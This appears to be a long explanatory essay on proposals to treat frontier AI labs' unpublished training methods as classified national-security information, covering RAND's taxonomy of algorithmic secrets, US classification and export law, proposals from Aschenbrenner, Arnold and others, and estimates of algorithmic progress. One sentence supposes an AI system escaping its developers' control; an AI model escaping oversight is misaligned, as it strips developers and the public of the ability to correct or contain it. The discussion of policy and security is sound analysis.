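# Proposals to Treat Frontier AI Algorithmic Secrets as National Security Information

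## Algorithmic secrets and the ways a government can protect information

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models of their time, rely on three main inputs: computing power, data, and the methods that turn the two into a working system. The labs publish some of these methods and keep others secret. Some writers and officials, most of them American, argue that the unpublished methods bear on national security and that the government should protect them much as it protects the design of nuclear weapons. They propose security clearances for researchers, formal classification, or laws against publication. In December 2026 Reuters reported, in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the government, was considering clearances for people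 in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography research.

How well such protection could work depends partly on training methods themselves, which are unusual things to protect, and partly on the law. Congress and successive presidents wrote most existing secrecy rules for other kinds of information, and several of those rules are poorly suited to a private company's research.

### What counts as an algorithmic secret

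*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research organization RAND, defines an "algorithmic insight" as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance by making it more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. An algorithmic secret is an algorithmic insight that its owner has not published. The definition covers both the idea and the practical details of making it work, but excludes computing hardware, raw datasets and finished models. It also excludes common knowledge such as backpropagation, the standard procedure by which neural networks learn from their errors, unless a company has packaged it into a proprietary implementation.

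Researchers often express efficiency gains as gains in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A lab that learns to reach the same performance with half the computation has doubled its effective compute without buying more chips.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights by the stage of a model's life cycle at which they apply. Their examples are all published methods, but current secrets are presumably similar.

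Training insights change how a lab designs a model or feeds it data. To train a language model, a lab adjusts the billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network predicts its training text well. With a fixed amount of computation, a lab that trains a bigger network has to use less text. The "Chinchilla" result of 2022 showed that labs had been making their networks too big and training them on too little text, and labs then shifted toward using more data. A competitor would have learned something useful from hearing that finding alone.

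Post-training insights improve a model after its long and expensive initial training. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, and the lab trains a second model to predict those preferences. The lab then adjusts the original model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This makes the original model much more helpful and better at following instructions, and it takes little computation compared with the initial training.

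Inference insights concern how to run a finished model. In speculative decoding, for example, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which can be quicker than having the large model produce every word in turn. Inference insights also include ways to get better answers from an unchanged model, such as prompting it to reason step by step.

Post-training and inference methods are relatively cheap to apply, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a small team, or even one person, could use them to amplify the abilities of a model that anyone can download. They decline to say which insights labs ought to withhold. Many insights improve AI generally, in medicine as much as in weapons work, and the researchers consider it highly contested whether society gains or loses when such methods spread.

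### How a method differs from a model's weights

Much of the earlier debate about AI security concerned model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A lab stores them as a large file. A thief who copies the file and has enough hardware can run the model straight away and fine-tune it for new purposes, without doing any of the original research.

A thief who obtains a method does not obtain a model. To benefit from the method, the thief needs computing power, data and capable engineers, and without them can do little more than sell it to someone who has them or use it to fill one particular gap. But a method can be reused across many models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of RLHF. An adversary who had learned the core technique before its publication would have gained no deployable model, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. They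 therefore judge certain insights to be, in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model.

It therefore seems that stolen weights would help almost anyone who can afford to run them, while a stolen training method would mostly help a state or company that already has large computing resources and is trying to catch up. Post-training and inference methods that need little computing power are an exception. Proposals to protect training methods are therefore mainly concerned with well-equipped rivals.

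Weights and methods differ just as much physically. A lab can keep weights on a few guarded servers, and an earlier RAND report on securing weights includes a rule that they never be stored on a laptop, which removes a class of attacks. No comparable rule is practical for a method, because it exists in code on developers' machines, in documentation, chat messages and slides, and in the memory of everyone who has worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider complete isolation of such knowledge extremely difficult and perhaps infeasible. They instead emphasize compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that each person sees only the part their work needs.

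A lab that wants to protect its methods must also protect its models' weights, because someone who has a model's weights can sometimes work out part of how the lab made it.

### What makes a method hard to keep secret

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, four properties affect how easily a method leaks: its size, how many people need access to it, the medium it exists in, and how much of it outsiders can observe. They add transferability and shelf life, which affect how much an adversary would want the method and have less to do with how well a lab can defend it.

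If a lab had discovered RLHF and tried to keep it secret, any employee who understood the idea could have carried it out of the building in memory, because it takes only three sentences to explain. A working system also includes instructions for the people who compare answers, the training code, and many choices about how to keep the process stable. An employee would have found it much harder to take all of these details, but a capable rival might have been able to reconstruct them once it knew the idea was worth pursuing.

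Access would have been another weak point. The inventors, the engineers who ran the training, and the staff who organized the human comparisons would all have needed to know the method. Even the people making the comparisons would have seen that the lab was collecting preferences between answers. A foreign intelligence service could have recruited any of these people, or one of them might have talked too freely at a conference.

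The same method would be found in source code, internal documents and people's memories. An adversary could try whichever was easiest, by breaking into a computer, stealing a document or starting a friendly conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite this overlap as their reason for not matching particular security measures to particular types of insight.

The observability of RLHF is harder to judge. Users would have quickly noticed that the new model followed instructions better than older ones, but they could not have told why. A subtle training trick may leave no outward sign, while competitors could readily notice and reverse-engineer the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. RLHF would probably have fallen between the two.

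RLHF scores very high on transferability because it works on language models in general. Nobody knows how long a single lab could have kept it secret, because researchers published the core technique in 2017, years before commercial chatbots made it famous. A secret can lose its value when a better method replaces it or somebody else discovers it independently. Direct preference optimization, a later technique, pursues the same goal as RLHF without the separate preference model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that some innovations give their owners an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain uniquely valuable for years.

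The RAND researchers found no strong link between a method's value and its complexity, so the most valuable methods are not necessarily the hardest to steal. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is compact enough that experts at their workshop thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A law that covered only files and documents would therefore miss much of what it was meant to protect.

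### The instruments available to a government

AI companies already rely on trade-secret law. According to *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), information generally qualifies if the company keeps it secret, for example through security measures and confidentiality obligations, and if it has commercial value because it is secret. This can cover architectures, research ideas, and even knowledge of what does not work. The owner can sue a thief, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges, but the law lets the owner publish the secret at any time and provides no claim against a competitor who discovers the same method independently.

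Ordinary classification does not leave that choice to the holder. Its rules come from Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009 (full text on the White House's *21st Century Government* page). The head of the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the system, confirmed in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order still governed classification in August 2026. Under the order, an authorized official may classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and the information must belong to a category listed in the order.

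Those categories, which include cryptology and scientific or technological matters relating to national security, could cover a good deal of AI research. The order applies to knowledge regardless of its physical form, so a method that exists only in a researcher's memory would qualify. However, officials may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, or classify anything in order to restrain competition. The time limits suit nuclear weapons better than software. If an official cannot set an earlier date, classification normally lasts ten years, or up to twenty-five if the sensitivity of the information requires it, whereas rivals may rediscover an AI technique within months.

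The larger obstacle is ownership. An official may classify information only if the US government owns it, produced it or had it produced, or controls it. A method that a private lab develops with its own staff, money and computers usually meets none of these conditions. The official then has no power under the order to mark the method Top Secret, even if certain that disclosure would do exceptionally grave damage. Work done under a government contract can be different, because the government may own or control the results, but most of the methods at issue came out of commercial research.

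Nuclear law closes the gap for nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry defines it as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because, on the usual reading, it is secret from the moment anyone creates it, without any official decision. Executive Order 13526 leaves this category to the Act.

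The Department of Energy can treat nuclear information as Restricted Data even when private persons generate it outside a government contract, whereas ordinary classification does not cover wholly private work. Under a rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must decide in writing whether such information qualifies and may not delegate the decision. The department must then announce that it has made a determination, but it need not reveal any details, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 1045.90*. Restricted Data covers only nuclear information, so a similar category for AI training methods would require new legislation.

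The government can also impose secrecy orders on private inventions, but only through the patent office. When an inventor applies for a patent, the Commissioner of Patents can show the application to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner must order the invention kept secret and withhold the patent. Under the statute, *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* (GovInfo), an order lasts up to one year, and the Commissioner can renew it each year. During a war or declared national emergency, it can last until some months after the war or emergency ends. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and apply for compensation. The government cannot issue such an order if a lab never files a patent application, and labs have little reason to file one for a method they want to keep secret.

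Export controls apply to privately owned technology and can require a company to obtain a license before it sends listed goods, software or technical know-how abroad. The law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export." If the government put a method under control, a lab with an international staff could in principle need a license for a conversation between two colleagues. The Commerce Department has traditionally administered these controls. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs but ultimately failed, according to the Jerusalem Post story.

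A security clearance is a government decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. Under the White House order, a cleared person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the particular information for their work. Clearances ordinarily control access to secrets the government already holds, but the NSA's reported plan would extend them to discoveries made by the labs' own researchers. Reuters could not establish how the agency would enforce such a requirement. Private employees on sensitive government projects often need clearances, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

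Pre-publication review lets an agency see research before the public does. People who receive clearances accept it as a condition of access, but an agency can also request it from researchers who have signed nothing. The NSA is considering rules that would give it something similar, a first look at any significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking. Reuters could not determine whether the agency meant its proposals as formal requirements.

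Officials can also make informal requests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause that work. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal it. VandeHei could not tell whether every lab had complied, but a day later Reuters' sources said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. An informal request needs no statute or finding of damage, and it gives the owner no order to appeal. A lab can in principle refuse, but it may be reluctant to when the same agency examines its unreleased models. VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several such models.

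## The proposals and the arguments for them

Proposals to protect training methods differ mainly in how much they leave to the labs. They range from companies guarding their own secrets, perhaps with government advice, to the government more or less taking over the research. Some authors recommend several of these measures and reserve the stricter ones for the most powerful systems.

### The proposals, from mild to severe

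The labs are already spending more on voluntary security. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024 (Ma 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Scale, which supplies training data, refuses to sell to Chinese labs. Fenkell (2026) argues in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, a statement of the company's position, that such data shows where American capabilities are heading. Raw data is not an algorithmic secret, but a dataset that a lab commissions for a specific purpose could reveal part of the method it is meant for. Scale also sells to the US military, so it has a commercial interest in making the refusal to sell to Chinese labs an industry standard.

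The government has mostly offered AI companies help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships could include intelligence about threats, simulated attacks, and help vetting staff. In Congress, Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, which would have the NSA look for weaknesses in advanced AI and write guidance against theft, sabotage and espionage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. Labs would not have to follow the guidance. OpenAI had asked for something firmer in March 2025, recommending that the government implement "personnel security controls" along with protections for model weights,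 according to an article that The Greek Courier (2025) reposted.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes government vetting of lab staff, with stricter checks for employees who have more access. Most foreign employees would need only a basic check of their status and of official screening lists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for weapons-related abilities would face questions about regular travel to certain countries, business ties there and contact with those countries' agents. The few who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face scrutiny closer to that for a security clearance. These examples are based on access to models, so it is unclear which check would apply to a researcher who knows a valuable training method but lacks such access.

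Other officials have considered excluding people by nationality. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to release two of its models to any foreign person, including its own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended the models worldwide until the department lifted the controls on June 30. Just Security also relays a report by The Information that administration officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models. In January, eleven senators asked for a ban on Chinese citizens at the government's national laboratories. They argued that vetting could not be enough because Chinese law forces citizens to assist the intelligence services, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026).

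The senators' reasoning would also count against every Chinese employee of an AI company, whatever that person had done. But Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. China is the main alternative destination for them, and a rule that drove some of them out would also send abroad whatever methods they remembered. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) also covers the NSA's reported plan for clearances and an early look at findings in AI cryptography. That plan would apply to one field of research and would combine vetting with some control over publication.

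The government could also bring a lab's methods under the existing classification rules by paying for the research. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, comes close to proposing this in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (War on the Rocks, August 2025). He objects to two milder policies, the Trump administration's light regulation and a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to make labs disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold argues that disclosure may suit a drug company, but that an advanced AI lab is more like a private nuclear facility and disclosure rules will not keep spies out of it.

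Arnold proposes sorting AI models into three tiers by risk. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to evaluate their safety and publish information about them, and the state would enforce secrecy for particularly sensitive assets, including novel algorithms. High-risk models would require government-audited data centers, federal clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. A task force of lab executives, independent scientists and security officials would set the boundaries between tiers, using criteria such as how well a model plans and how much it can do on its own.

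Arnold describes the cost of security as a co-investment through federal partnerships, which suggests that the government would use contracts. Contracts would not cover a lab that took no government money, and compelling that lab to keep its algorithms secret would probably require a new law. The tiers also classify models rather than methods, and a method usually exists before the powerful model that uses it. Researchers might test a new training method on a small, harmless model and publish the method before anyone had built a system that met the criteria for secrecy.

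A law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act could cover private research directly. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) sketches such a law. Alex Mark was at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organizations concerned with AI risk. Congress would authorize certain agencies to classify different forms of AI research, including research done outside government, and anyone who published it would face consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information. The law would govern the discoveries that make new models possible. The paper pairs it with a licensing system for the models themselves, which would require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

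Mark and Scher do not settle whether AI research would be born secret. In one passage, agencies classify research, which implies that it is not secret until someone decides to classify it. In another, researchers release their findings once the government has declassified them, which implies that the findings start out secret. Under the first version, a graduate student could publish a new training method unless an official intervened. Under the second, the student might commit an offense by publishing before an official had heard of it. Mark and Scher call both licensing and classification "sound policies" but say that they do not specifically endorse prioritizing either. They expect courts to treat classification as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, and so to presume it unconstitutional.

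A draft treaty on the companion website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would go beyond secrecy by banning some AI research, which would stop even people who already know a method from developing it. Its *Article VIII* divides restricted research into "Controlled" and "Banned" categories and lets an international secretariat move the boundary between them. The commentary discusses the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent.

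Some US officials may have considered classifying AI research in 2024. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen met Biden administration officials that May and found the meetings "absolutely horrifying", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss in an interview that he had said to the officials that they could not restrict mathematics that was already public. By his account, they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

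TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later disputed Andreessen's claim that officials wanted only a few companies to build AI. His objection did not cover the remark about physics. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, answered "True" when the interview circulated again in March 2026, according to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026). Sacks did not serve in the Biden administration, so his answer adds little support, and the physics remark still rests on Andreessen's word.

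The most severe step is a project that the government runs or closely controls. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), who had worked at OpenAI on controlling future AI systems, made the best-known case for security at this level in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published that June. Its chapter "Lock Down the Labs" calls for data centers with no outside network connection and the physical protection of a secure military base. Research staff would need clearances, work in rooms built for handling classified information, and accept regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". Running any code would require several people's approval, and the NSA or a similar agency would keep trying to break in to test the defenses.

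Aschenbrenner does not name the law under which the government could impose this on a private company. He says it would be possible only with government help, and cites a security expert's estimate that cutting the chance of a successful Chinese theft below 10 percent would more or less require a government project. Arnold agrees with much of this diagnosis but says a full Manhattan Project-style program may not be necessary.

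### The argument for secrecy

The argument for the stricter proposals depends on four claims: training methods give a large advantage, rivals are trying to steal them, labs cannot stop a state from doing so without help, and secrecy would preserve the advantage. Aschenbrenner defends all four.

Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms improve computing efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. At that rate, two years of progress has the same effect as ten times as much computing power, and four years has the same effect as a hundred times as much. He guesses that US export controls on advanced chips have tripled the cost of computing for Chinese labs. By his figures, a single year of leaked methods would cancel the effect of those controls. RAND similarly estimates that efficiency rose roughly threefold each year for language models between 2012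 and 2023.

Aschenbrenner also thought that some methods would matter more than any such multiple. In 2024 labs were running short of new text to train on, and he expected that more computing power would soon help little without a new approach, perhaps training models by trial and error or on data written by other models. A country without the new approach would make little further progress, however many chips it had. This is why he wanted strong protection for methods years earlier than for weights. The weights of a model that will soon be obsolete are of little use to a thief, but the labs were already inventing the methods for its successors.

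These figures measure how fast the whole field improves, not how far one country leads. If Chinese researchers make the same discoveries a few months later, the American advantage is a few months of progress, whatever the annual rate. Aschenbrenner argues that the past is a poor guide to future leads. Until about 2022, labs published nearly everything, so everyone advanced together. Since then the leading labs have stopped publishing their advances, and he considers academic research "surprisingly irrelevant" to the frontier. He therefore expected American labs to pull years ahead unless their secrets leaked. That forecast depends on the discoveries being hard to repeat, which the annual rate of progress cannot establish.

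The claim that rivals want these methods has better support. Aschenbrenner cites the arrest of a Chinese national accused of copying AI code from Google, and a statement by the FBI's director that China's hacking operation exceeded those of all major nations combined. He also lists what intelligence services have done elsewhere, including breaking into iPhones with only a phone number and getting inside an isolated nuclear weapons program. Arnold also cites an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which describes how an attacker could work out the design of a small AI model from the power consumption of the hardware running it.

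The evidence that foreign services have already taken the labs' most important methods is thinner. Both Aschenbrenner and Arnold repeat Andreessen's description of the labs as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, reports that Andreessen made the remark while comparing advanced AI with the atomic bomb. In the passage that Aschenbrenner quotes, Andreessen also says that China receives "nightly downloads" of American AI research, but he introduces this as "my own assumption". Arnold says only that Chinese intelligence probably has access to important intellectual property. Aschenbrenner also heard from friends that the Chinese company ByteDance had offered jobs to nearly everyone named on a paper about Google's Gemini model. If so, ByteDance was trying to gain knowledge by hiring, which better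 computer security would not prevent.

It is less clear whether the labs could protect themselves. Aschenbrenner points out that Russian hackers broke into Microsoft, which has far more security staff than an AI startup. The expert he cites thought that even after a crash effort by private companies, China could probably steal a model's weights if it made the theft its top priority. Aschenbrenner is more hopeful about protecting methods, because he thinks only dozens of people at a lab need to know the essential details of a given breakthrough. A lab could vet those people, separate their work from everyone else's and watch them closely.

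Aschenbrenner supports this with the example of quantitative trading firms. People told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy such a firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets without clearances or classification. The example suggests that private companies can protect ideas that are quick to explain from ordinary competitors, and Aschenbrenner accepts that labs could do the same against ordinary economic espionage. But it is weak evidence that they could withstand a state willing to blackmail an employee. For that he wants powers that only a government has, such as intrusive vetting and the threat of prison for leaks. Governments have also failed to protect their secrets, and his own list of successful intelligence operations includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government.

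Just Security gives a more specific reason for government help. Most frontier labs are based in California, where an employer that commissions an investigative report on a job candidate must disclose what the inquiry covers and let the candidate request a copy. A specialist in economic espionage told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because companies don't want to show their assessment to a suspected spy. The government could keep the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation, or Congress could exempt certain jobs from the state's rules. Neither solution requires classifying training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise conclude that some protective measures might need government support and years of preparation.

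The last step in the argument is that secrecy would preserve the advantage without slowing the labs' work too much. Aschenbrenner argues that each lab has too little reason to accept security measures that slow it down, because it would fall behind its competitors, but that the country would gain if every lab accepted them. He writes that an American lead that grows at 90 percent of its previous speed is better than one that rivals instantly steal in full.

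This comparison assumes that every secret leaks now and that none would leak under the controls. If half of new methods already stay secret and controls slow research by 10 percent, the controls must raise that share above 56 percent before the national lead grows any faster, which seems achievable. If 90 percent already stay secret, even perfect controls with the same slowdown would gain nothing. They would also gain nothing if at least half of new methods already stay secret and the full list of measures halves the speed of research. Aschenbrenner treats 10 percent as an example and does not estimate how much his own list would slow research.

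Aschenbrenner also draws on the history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, had no published result to check against, and turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. He argues that this ultimately doomed the German project. Mark and Scher tell the same story but note that the basic science behind the bomb was already public and that building one took enormous infrastructure. The graphite case shows that secrecy can leave a rival's mistake uncorrected, but Fermi's silence would have achieved very little if the Germans had measured graphite correctly.

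### Two aims that call for different secrets

Most of these authors want secrecy both to keep a national lead and to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. The RAND report warns that stolen insights could save adversaries years of work and that some might lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities. Mark and Scher also want to keep research from malicious users and valuable intellectual property from rival states. The two aims often require hiding different methods from different people.

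Only a few companies and governments could use a technique that cuts the cost of a very large training run by a third. Someone who wants to preserve the American lead would hide it from Chinese labs but could let every American lab have it. Keeping it from small groups, such as terrorists, would achieve almost nothing directly, because they have no use for it. By contrast, a cheap adjustment that makes a freely downloadable model much better at helping someone build a biological weapon would hardly change the balance between two large states. But to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, the government would have to keep that adjustment from everyone without a strong reason to know it, including Americans.

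The two aims also differ in how long a secret is worth keeping. Once China has found the cheaper training technique, the United States has little lead left to protect by hiding it. The weapons technique would still be worth hiding after China had it, and the two governments would then share an interest in keeping it from others. Aschenbrenner similarly observes that the United States works hard to keep nuclear weapons from hostile states even though it would remain far ahead of them. The treaty in If Anyone Builds It would make all its members, including rivals, partners in restricting the same research.

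Export controls and the proposed bans on foreign employees address the risk that someone will help a rival state, though nationality is a crude guide to who might do so. These rules do little to stop an American who wants to publish a dangerous technique on principle. Secrecy also offers limited protection against an AI system that escapes its developers' control, since the developers already know the method. Mark and Scher's licensing system would address that danger more directly than their classification system.

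For some methods, the two aims conflict. A government concerned only with its lead might have wanted to keep RLHF secret. But RLHF also helps train models to refuse harmful requests, so a government worried about dangerous systems might have wanted every developer in the world to use it.

### Whether secrecy would speed up a race

Aschenbrenner expects secrecy to make competition with China safer. He argues that if the United States is one or two years ahead, it can take an extra six months to make a powerful system safe, but if it leads by only one or two months, both sides would rush and skip precautions. He adds that a slight lead might not be enough, because China could build larger data centers faster and might be less cautious.

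Secrecy could also make the race worse. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) warns that leaders who believe in an imminent and decisive contest could "rationalize almost anything" to win it. Kannegieter cites the red scares and the domino theory, which helped lead the United States into Vietnam, and argues that nationalizing AI labs and limiting the role of foreign researchers could stifle the collaboration needed to solve hard problems. These examples concern the effects of fear on policy in general and do not show that secrecy itself makes states move faster.

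Aschenbrenner's own account contains a more direct reason to expect this. He calls it a "saving grace" that China's leaders probably did not yet believe in the importance of advanced AI and so had not begun their most extreme espionage. A program that put thousands of researchers into guarded buildings would be hard to hide, and those leaders would infer from it that the United States considered the technology decisive. They might respond with the extreme espionage that the program was meant to withstand. They would also know less about American progress and might assume the worst. Aschenbrenner could answer that China will reach the same conclusion anyway. If so, a crackdown would only hasten its response, and the United States would at least be better prepared.

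The extra time that a lead provides makes AI safer only if the leading country slows down when it finds a problem. Secrecy could also hinder an agreement to slow down together, since each side would need to check what the other was doing. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States and China use their talks on AI to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. Verification need not reveal every training method, but it would be harder if both governments treated most facts about AI research as secret.

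### How the forecasts of 2024 look in December 2026

Aschenbrenner considered the matter urgent because he forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could arrive as soon as 2027. If AGI had been decades away, there would have been time to try milder measures first. Kannegieter disputed the forecast two months after the essay appeared and noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on it.

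Kannegieter argued that language models matched patterns and could not really reason. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, solved fewer than one in ten arithmetic problems once the numbers reached five digits. On a set of abstract puzzles, the best model scored 43 percent, against a human average of 84 percent. Kannegieter also doubted that researchers would soon overcome the shortage of training data or stop models from making things up. AI researchers in one survey saw an even chance that AI could automate complex work, such as AI research, by 2060. If AGI arrived even a decade later than Aschenbrenner predicted, Kannegieter argued, the world would have time for safety research and diplomacy, and desperate measures would be unnecessary.

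The evidence about reasoning is now badly out of date, as the models' recent progress on code-breaking shows. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter that, in IFP's summary, says the companies are close to fully automating AI research and development. The signatories asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of that research through international coordination. Full automation could still be delayed, so Aschenbrenner's date of 2027 may prove too early. But his forecast has held up much better than the survey's date of 2060, and the argument that there is plenty of time is now much weaker.

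His forecast about leaks is harder to judge. In June 2024 he wrote that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Public evidence cannot easily prove him right or wrong, because someone who memorizes a method may leave no trace, and a Chinese lab that uses the same method may have discovered it independently. This is a weakness in a forecast meant to justify drastic measures.

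Faster progress could both strengthen and weaken the case for secrecy. If AI systems can do much of the work of AI research, a stolen method is worth more, because a rival can build on it quickly. But a rival with capable systems of its own could also rediscover the method sooner, so the secret would lose its value sooner. Aschenbrenner wanted the labs to begin in 2024 and tighten security step by step, because he thought that imposing extreme measures without earlier preparation would be much more painful and would slow research far more.

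## Measurements of what algorithmic secrets are worth and how long they last

The argument for secrecy treats a leaked method as equivalent to extra computing power for whoever obtains it. How much extra depends on how quickly AI methods improve and how far the victim is ahead of its rivals. Researchers have measured both, though none set out to estimate what a secret is worth. Most central estimates say that methods improve by a factor of two to six a year. The best freely downloadable models have mostly trailed the best closed ones by two to six months.

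### How fast methods improve

The threefold yearly gain in the RAND report matches a result in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. In that paper, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how much less computation a lab needed each year to reach the same performance. They analyzed about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's size, the amount of text it was trained on, and how well it predicted passages from standard collections such as Wikipedia articles.

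They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to the resources behind it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction error, N is the number of adjustable values in the network, D is the amount of training text, and the other symbols are constants. A bigger network or more text lowers the error. Ho and colleagues then give N and D more weight each year, so that in the formula a network from 2020 behaves like a larger one from 2015. They measure progress by the rate of increase that best fits the data. This rate implies that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is equivalent to a gain of about 2.7 times per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

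This result is now history. The data stop in 2023 and cover only initial training, so they miss reasoning models and most post-training methods.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to cover more of what modern models can do. No single test can compare models that are many years apart, because it will be too hard for the old ones or too easy for the new ones. The researchers took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, and used the overlaps to place every model's capability and every test's difficulty on one scale. They then related capability C to training computation F:

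C = k · log F + b

Here k is the capability gained from extra computation when the method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama models, which Meta trained at several sizes with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

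The sixfold figure is uncertain. Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it change the estimate a lot. The three Llama families gave yearly gains of about 4x, 5x and 20x, and the full range of uncertainty is from 1x (no progress) to 50x. The researchers distrusted the 20x result but had no strong reason to drop it.

Prices provide another estimate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers explain part of the fall. When they looked only at open models and adjusted for falling hardware prices, they attributed about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts this gain at 3.22-fold for one difficult science test, with a 90 percent interval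 of 1.54 to 6.75. These are savings in running a model, so their agreement with the 2024 figure for training may be partly luck.

### Why the estimates differ

A single yearly figure may not make sense. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together, the innovations reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains and far less than the 22,000-fold saving that the 2024 paper had extrapolated for 2014 to 2023.

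They attribute this to a few innovations that save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. One is the transformer, which replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Another is the Chinchilla rule for balancing network size against training text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of 2023 training runs, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule by a factor of 3.7. By their estimate, all the innovations from 2012 to 2023 together cut it by a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 times a year. They extrapolated these numbers from experiments many thousands of times smaller. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites an older total of 6,930 from the same research, about twice as much.

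The same secret is worth more to a thief with more computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25.

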